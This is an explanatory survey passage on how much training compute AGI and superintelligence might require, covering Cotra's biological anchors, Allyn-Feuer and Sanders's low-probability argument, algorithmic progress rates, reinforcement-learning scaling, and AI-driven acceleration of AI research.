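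Overall, the changes moved the forecast earlier. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and the median date moved to 2040. Part of the shift came from correcting the 2020 report, which had underestimated how much compute a dollar buys by nearly a factor of ten. That correction affects when someone can afford the training run, but not how large the run must be.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy also kept the compute requirement, taking its median of 10³⁶ FLOP from Cotra's distribution, but changed the estimate of how fast the world gets there. In a simple version where AI doesn't help, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first and later about two and a half times a year. At those rates, the ten-thousandfold increase from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI would take about eight years. When AI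 speeds up research on chips and algorithms, the median across the simulations falls to about three years. This speedup and higher spending moved the median date for AGI from Cotra's original 2053 to 2043.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, the co-author of the Direct Approach, gave a personal distribution for the required compute, centred near 10³² FLOP with that year's algorithms. Its standard deviation was three orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP. Barnett had started from the Direct Approach's estimate and moved a few orders of magnitude down, because that method gives an upper bound. Barnett also thought the result was reasonable given recent progress, estimating that GPT-4 used perhaps a thousand times the effective compute of GPT-3 and that 10³² FLOP was about 2.3 more jumps of that size away. Barnett was replying to a commenter who found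 a distribution peaking near 10³⁵ FLOP too high. The commenter had suggested about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 10²⁹ FLOP, because developers would find more efficient ways to train capable systems than imitating people.

### Are brains and evolution good guides?

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the biological anchors framework treats compute as the key bottleneck to AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he distrusted the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. The 2026 retrospective argues that no such paradigm has arrived, and that most progress since 2020 has come from more compute and measurable gains in efficiency. It also says Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive sooner than the biological anchors report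 forecast.

Another objection is that, even if compute matters, brains may not use it as AI does. The Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters is best when the only limit on adding data is the compute needed to process it. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in twice as much through its senses. A reader of Cotra's update argued that evolution may therefore have favoured large brains that learn from little data, and that a much smaller model with plenty of data might do as well. If so, matching the brain would take fewer than 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

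Evolution is an even worse guide, and Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) wrote a report on criticisms of the evolution anchor. Cotra recognised some of the problems. Ecology rather than efficiency determined the size of animal populations, and luck often decided which animals survived. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft very well, yet its training took less compute than the animals in the evolution anchor perform in one second. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is therefore better evidence of how much compute would be enough than of how much is necessary.

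The forecast's main error was underestimating the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than they assumed. With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. That date fits current expectations, but it doesn't confirm the compute requirement, which nobody can check until somebody trains AGI.

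Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model gets feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it also considers the shortest horizon ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. Language models get most of their training from feedback on the next token, yet Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that they can often complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check. That is some evidence for the anchors that imply less compute.

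Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate because its feedback comes later. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating compute separately for each phase of training, using that phase's own horizon length, but its author had not tested the idea.

### The argument that AGI by 2043 is under 1% likely

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, argued that earlier estimates of the brain's computation were far too low. They put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least about 100,000 times Cotra's figure. A factor of about 1,000 comes from the complexity of real neurons. In one experiment, reproducing the behaviour of a single neuron took an artificial network of about 1,000 units. Another factor of about 100 comes from counting every time a neuron could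 fire, perhaps 100 times a second, rather than only the times it does.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nevertheless estimate no more training compute than Cotra does. They prefer the lifetime anchor because people learn their jobs in one lifetime, and they doubt that a genome of a few billion bits could hold much of evolution's learning. Thirty years of computation at their estimate of the brain's speed comes to about 10³⁰ FLOP. A second calculation, which scales up an estimate by the chip company Cerebras, gives almost 10³⁵ FLOP. At 2023 prices, training would have cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion.

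Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic mainly because of the cost of running the system afterwards. A machine with the brain's computing power would need 100,000 to a million H100s, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They wanted AGI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour, which is roughly five orders of magnitude cheaper. They expected chips to improve only 10- to 100-fold. Electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour for a million H100s, and the energy efficiency of transistors is close to physical limits. To save the rest, the AGI would have to need at least a thousand times less computation than a brain. They had little idea how likely that was, so they spread their probability evenly over ten ranges for the computation needed, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more.

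Low running costs are one of ten steps in their argument, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
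| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a low figure, but they reply that they allowed for different technical routes and estimated each step's probability assuming the previous steps had succeeded. Their estimate for chip production, for example, assumes that AGI is already cheap and efficient and that people are eager to build more of it.

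The second step no longer holds for work done on a computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought an AI might have to practise its tasks one after another for 20 to 30 years, as people do, unless somebody found a new way to train it. Models have since learned software engineering in far less time, by training on existing text and code and by practising in many copies at once. There is less evidence that this approach works for physical jobs or jobs where feedback is slow.

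The brain-based estimate of the compute needed to run an AI system is also now clearly too high for software engineering. Its low end is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a million times less. Nobody knows whether the same would hold for every job.

If the first three steps were certain, the product would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. If AGI also had to do only intellectual work, the robot step would be unnecessary and the product would be about 17%. The remaining doubt would concern chip production, regulation, war and other disruptions, and would have almost nothing to do with how much compute it takes to train AGI.

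### The estimates side by side

The figures below are for different targets and algorithms from different years, so a lower number doesn't always mean a more optimistic view. For comparison, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could supply about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year.

| Estimate | Target | Method | Algorithm year | Central value (FLOP) | Spread (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | Six biological anchors | 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ for the likeliest anchor | Anchor medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ |
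| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AGI | Cotra's distribution | 2020 | 10³⁶ | As for Cotra |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks | 10,000 times less than AGI | 2020 | 10³² | 10²⁸ to 10³⁵, with AGI held at 10³⁶ |
| Barak | Above-average employee in many remote jobs | Guess at model size, 20 tokens per parameter | 2022 | None given | 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Transformative AI, soft upper bound | Direct Approach, original constants | 2022 | 10³⁵ | 10²⁸ to 10⁴² (middle 70%) |
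| Barnett and Besiroglu, recalculated | Transformative AI, soft upper bound | Direct Approach, refitted constants | 2022 | 3 × 10³² | Not calculated |
| Barnett | Transformative AI | Personal judgement, starting from the Direct Approach | 2023 | 10³² | 10²⁹ to 10³⁵ (one standard deviation) |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Human-level AGI | Brain computation over 30 years, and a scaled-up Cerebras estimate | Algorithms not yet invented in 2023 | None given | 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ |

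## How do better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change the estimates?

Nearly all the estimates above assume training methods from 2020 to 2023, and most count only pretraining. Researchers have since found methods that need less compute for the same result. Companies have also put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before they answer. Each change reduces the pretraining needed for a given ability, though estimates of the reduction vary widely.

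### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure gains in training efficiency is to pick a level of ability and track the smallest training run that reaches it. If that takes 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP the next, training has become four times more efficient. The other common method is to fit a scaling law to many models at once, with an extra term for the date.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law of this kind to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, or 22,000 times over the whole period.

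Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by that study's first author, Anson Ho, found error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and models max out most benchmarks within a few years, so each trend depends on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a gain of more than 200 million times a year. Ho's best guess is now 10 times a year, including gains made after pretraining, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

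MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure. This figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls, and matching a model is easier than reaching a new level first. A later model can learn from a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but the teacher had to be trained first. The first AGI would have no stronger model to learn from, so this rate probably overstates how fast the compute needed to build it is falling.

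Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient over that period, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Efficiency also varied within single companies, by 41-fold between models near the top and bottom of the range. At the frontier, however, 80–90% of performance came from the amount of compute, and better methods mattered more for improving small models than for improving the best ones.

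### Do the gains depend on scale?

Using a single yearly rate means assuming that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by removing recent innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for the methods they couldn't test brought the total to 76, far below 22,000.

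They then trained models of different sizes using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to about 10²² FLOP, the typical large run of 2023, gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla's better split between parameters and data.

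The extrapolation is long, because the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from two inventions whose benefits grew as training compute increased. The measured rate of progress then depends on which older model is used for comparison. Modern mixture-of-experts models improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but keep a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. Epoch AI had suggested something similar in its compute framework, noting that algorithms for chess and several mathematical problems had improved about as fast as hardware, which would be an odd coincidence unless better hardware was helping researchers find or use better algorithms.

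Better data is the other large source of progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that combined a public model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year. The experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and many improvements in model design matter mainly because they stop very large runs from failing. Careful filtering may also help a small model more than a large one, which has room to learn from mediocre text too.

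Finding better methods takes compute as well. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of what OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax each spent on compute for research and development. The estimates of AGI compute cover only the final run.

### Converting 10³² FLOP into 2026 terms

Matthew Barnett's personal estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI was centred near 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. To convert it to 2026 terms, we divide it by three years of gains in algorithmic efficiency. At the slow rate of 1.57 times a year, efficiency rises by a factor of 1.57³ ≈ 3.9, and the requirement falls to 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 10 times a year, the requirement falls a thousandfold, to 10²⁹ FLOP.

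| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Requirement in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small pretraining runs | 1.57 | 3.9 | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 23 | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1,000 | 10²⁹ |
| MIRI, catch-up models | 60 | 216,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

At the slow rate, the requirement is still 130 times what all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could supply in a year, while at the 10-fold rate it is half of what those chips could supply in a year.

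The rate is harder to choose because the benefits of some algorithmic improvements depend on scale. Developers were already using Transformers and the Chinchilla ratio by 2023, so Barnett's figure includes the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important, and they can't be counted twice. That favours a slow rate, unless researchers have since found other methods whose benefits grow with scale. If they have, the reduction in compute at 10³² FLOP could be much larger than any measured so far. The 10-fold rate relies heavily on gains from better data and post-training, and nobody has tested whether those gains would hold in a run 100,000 times larger than today's.

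### Scaling reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss can keep creeping towards its floor, but reinforcement learning aims at a higher success rate, which levels off at 100% or below. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to models practising maths problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of problems a model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is its share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run that uses nine times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain, and a run ten times larger than that adds only another 9% of the possible gain.

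Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This extrapolates by a factor of two, whereas Marin's pretraining forecasts reach 300 times beyond the data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests predictions 10 to 100 times beyond the fitted runs, which, according to the paper, earlier work had not done.

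The ceiling can also change. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings. The ceiling also applies to only one kind of problem, and there is no curve covering all the jobs people do that could be extrapolated to AGI.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training on maths. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so training mostly concentrated the model's answers on strategies it already had. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new,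 or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

### How much compute goes into it, and how good are the returns?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the software company Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining in its coding model Composer 1.5.

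For a while, this almost replaced growth in pretraining at OpenAI. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, which would explain why o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

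In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute and that the gains available for little compute are nearly over. OpenAI's charts show o1's scores on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. The training curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

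Ord compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Two earlier studies suggest that using 1,000 times more compute to answer is worth about as much as one such step. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does, its compute would have to grow a millionfold to give the same boost. One reason is that reinforcement learning may reveal only whether a long answer was right, so by Ord's estimate it supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

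Poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while it used little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 2 times, and a third raises it to 11 times. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total compute by almost ten.

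Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, points out that his slopes come from a few points on company charts and that better algorithms can change them. The best recipe tested by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the training cost. The millionfold figure is the product of several rough exchange rates, so it could easily be wrong by orders of magnitude. Ord's cost argument still holds without that figure, because once reinforcement learning is as large as pretraining, scaling it further substantially raises the total training cost.

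Using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining doubles the training compute, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The effect on ability is larger. According to Ho's review, the gain from early reasoning models on some science and maths tests was equivalent to that from about ten times the training compute, though a good part of it came from the models' longer answers.

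### Compute spent while answering

A model can use more compute on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning. On another version of the AIME test, the score of Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, rose from 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute, about the same slope as o1's. Its predecessor gave answers about 30 times shorter and scored only slightly below the same trend line. Training had improved the reasoning a little and made much longer reasoning useful.

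Trying many times also helps if something can recognise a correct answer. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, one model that Cheng and colleagues tested succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts, but solved 34% of the puzzles at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on maths, those figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. On maths problems, training more often raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

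If the exchange rate Ord used held for AGI, using 1,000 times more compute per answer would reduce a training requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP to 10²⁷. For a model with a trillion active parameters, lengthening an answer from 1,000 tokens to a million would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 83 minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation. At $2.50 an hour, the low end of the prices implied by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, that would cost about $3.50, which is cheap if the answer replaces a day of expert work but very expensive if it replaces a web search.

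This calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, scores on some tests stop rising long before a thousandfold increase, and some tasks are beyond a model however long it reasons. Second, the 10-fold yearly rate behind the figure of 10²⁹ already includes gains from training that helps models use long answers, so applying the full discount on top of it counts some of the same gain twice.

A company pays for training once but for answers every time, so Ord expects longer reasoning to be a lasting expense. In its reply, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% right in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total price still fell about threefold in eight months. *The Price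 of Progress* (2025) also estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year and attributes about threefold of it to better algorithms, with cheaper hardware and competition also contributing.

### The estimates against what models can do

Companies don't publish the training compute of their newest models, but two published figures allow a rough estimate. Ord puts the pretraining behind o3 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. Two and a half years of such growth gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, today's models were trained with less than a ten-thousandth of 10³² FLOP.

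In late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The research organisation METR measures the length of software and research tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's finding that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown almost sevenfold a year. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth and more compute for the rest.

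One reading is that the estimates were too high. Some systems can now prove famous open problems, using a small fraction of the compute in most of the estimates. Few people in 2020 would have expected such systems to fall far short of AGI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also shifts its whole distribution down, because the Direct Approach gives only an upper bound. It multiplies each value's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured on a logarithmic scale, by five sevenths. That adjustment alone lowers 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰.

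Faster algorithmic progress could also explain the gap, even if the original requirements were right. Tom Davidson estimated that training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, six years of progress would cut this to 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of current training runs. At Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 times a year, it would still be 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But this explanation is partly circular, because researchers infer the rate of progress from how capable models are for their compute. They can therefore attribute almost any surprising ability to better algorithms and leave the original estimate unchanged.

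The other reading is that replacing most human workers is harder than these feats. A computer can check a proof or test a program, so mathematics and programming are well suited to reinforcement learning and repeated attempts, but the work in many jobs can't be checked this way. Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies pay for separate training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A system that learned as people do would pick up such skills on the job, so the need to teach them one by one suggests that AGI is further away than the headline results imply.

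Some experimental evidence supports this. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same maths problems, both got better at maths, but on many other subjects one model improved where the other got worse. The models were small, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, and frontier companies train on a far wider range of tasks. Still, the result shows that skill gained in a subject with checkable answers doesn't reliably carry over to others.

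Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI progress but probably not stop it from accelerating. It considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to gather. In that case, data collection could limit progress towards AGI however much compute was available.

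Both readings can be partly right, because they concern different targets. The larger estimates were too high for checkable work such as proofs and much of software engineering, since models already do this work after training runs of perhaps 10²⁷ FLOP. Today's abilities are weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. They make a requirement as large as 10³⁶ FLOP less plausible, but they don't show whether the remaining jobs need ten times more compute, a million times more, or mainly data and methods that nobody has yet.

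## Would superintelligence need more compute than AGI?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the compute needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. Scaling laws give no direct figure because researchers fit them to models' loss on text that people wrote. A model that reached the lowest possible loss, E, would write as people do, and the formula doesn't describe performance beyond that.

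Predicting text can take more ability than writing it. A scientist reports an experiment's result after running it, but a model predicting the report would have to work out the result beforehand. A model with a loss close to E might therefore be superhuman in some ways, but passages that require such ability are too rare for us to tell from the average loss when that happens. Reinforcement learning can take a model past human level, as it did in Go, but each of its scaling curves covers only one kind of task.

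A developer might get from AGI to superintelligence by training a larger model, running many copies of the AGI, or having the AGI improve its own algorithms. Training a larger model would take much more computation, while the other two might need few or no new chips.

### Larger training runs

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) contains the best-known estimate of how ability grows with compute near the human level. Davidson estimates that AGI would need 10,000 times as much training compute as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and calls this difference the "effective FLOP gap".

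The evidence for this figure is thin. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which would take about 100,000 times as much compute (300 × 300). Comparing brain sizes gives a much smaller estimate. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so "extrapolating heroically", as Davidson puts it, a brain ten times larger would have about 120 more. That seems enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute.

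Other considerations could also widen or narrow the gap. If AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds, but had to wait months for each lesson on the rest, the gap would exceed 100,000. On the other hand, many jobs are hard to automate in part. If companies find it too awkward to automate a fifth of a job, AI may have to be close to AGI before it can usefully do even 20% of the work.

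The gap ends at AGI, so it doesn't measure the distance to superintelligence. If we extend the brain comparison upwards, another 120 IQ points would take 100 times Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI, or 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the 100-fold increase would take about two years. I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate, because IQ ranks people against other people, so a score far above everyone's has no clear meaning, and because human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten.

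### More copies and faster thinking

The hardware that trains a model can also run it. Suppose training AGI takes 10²⁹ FLOP, Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI after three years of tenfold algorithmic progress, and lasts 100 days. The cluster then performs about 1.2 × 10²² useful operations per second. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the model has 29 trillion parameters. Generating a token therefore takes 5.8 × 10¹³ operations, and the cluster can generate 200 million tokens per second.

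If one worker's thinking amounts to ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, that is the output of 20 million people. The figure changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens a second per worker | 20 million |
| The same, with chips a third as efficient as in training | 7 million |
| The same as the first row, but the AI needs 100 times more tokens than a person | 200,000 |
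| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, Cotra's central estimate for the brain | 12 million |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker, Cotra's estimate for a model of similar ability | 1.2 million |

The copies could also work around the clock, which gives about four times the hours of a 40-hour week.

In the token-based calculation, 100 times more training compute gives only ten times more workers, because the model also becomes ten times larger. So the more compute AGI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run. Davidson calculates that about 10 trillion AGIs could run if training takes 10³⁶ FLOP and running each one takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, both assuming 2020 algorithms. If AGI took less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

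Many copies of a competent worker may not match one brilliant worker. A thousand ordinary chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to the world champion. Copies help more when there is a way to pick out the best answer. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment on maths problems in which generating 100 solutions and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer who used spare computing power this way might automate all cognitive work with a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller than otherwise needed.

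Faster thinking is more useful than extra copies when each step depends on the one before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold speed-up of researchers to a "time warp bubble" in which they get ten days for every day outside. A team ten times as large would achieve less. The cluster in the example could run 2 million workers at 100 tokens a second instead of 20 million at ten, but this trade has a limit because a model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next.

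### AI that improves its own algorithms

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because research on algorithms would speed up. In 2023, human researchers were doubling algorithmic efficiency about once a year. AGI would increase the labour available for this research more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. At one doubling a month, effective compute would rise a hundredfold in about seven months without any more chips.

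Whether that pace would last depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields roughly 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If that doubles the rate of research, progress accelerates, because 1.25 is above 1.

But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, and the compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the rate of research by only √2, an increase of about 41%. This has the same effect as cutting the 1.25 to 0.63, so progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last until someone adds hardware.

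One reply is that better ideas can replace experiments. A researcher with good judgement about what to try needs fewer attempts to find an improvement, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. The counterargument is that the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale, as Gundlach's team found for the Transformer. If so, researchers would miss these methods in small experiments and would need ever larger experiments as models grew.

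Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour L and experiment compute K start at 1 with equal weight, the rate of research is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows but compute doesn't. The middle row is the limiting case ρ = 0, in which R is the square root of K × L.

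| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.3 times faster | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

Below 1, the inputs are complements, and fixed compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. Above 1, they are substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour and compute are substitutes in their baseline specification, but complements in a second, based on "frontier experiments", which accounts for the size of the leading models at the time. Measured in operations, research compute became much cheaper and more plentiful over the decade, but an experiment close to the size of the leading models kept getting more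 expensive because the models grew. The choice between the two specifications therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough, which the two sides already disagree about and data from four companies can't settle.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR published better evidence in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

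The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for this drop. Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

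Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the research labour. Cotra reasons that because progress also comes from growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times faster. If experiments and labour matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of that speed-up, to between four and nine times as much. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so the labour needed may by now be about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

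This evidence changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change. Its preferred method was to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate until AI could replace them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then used METR's report to calculate that AI had made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of this below 4%.

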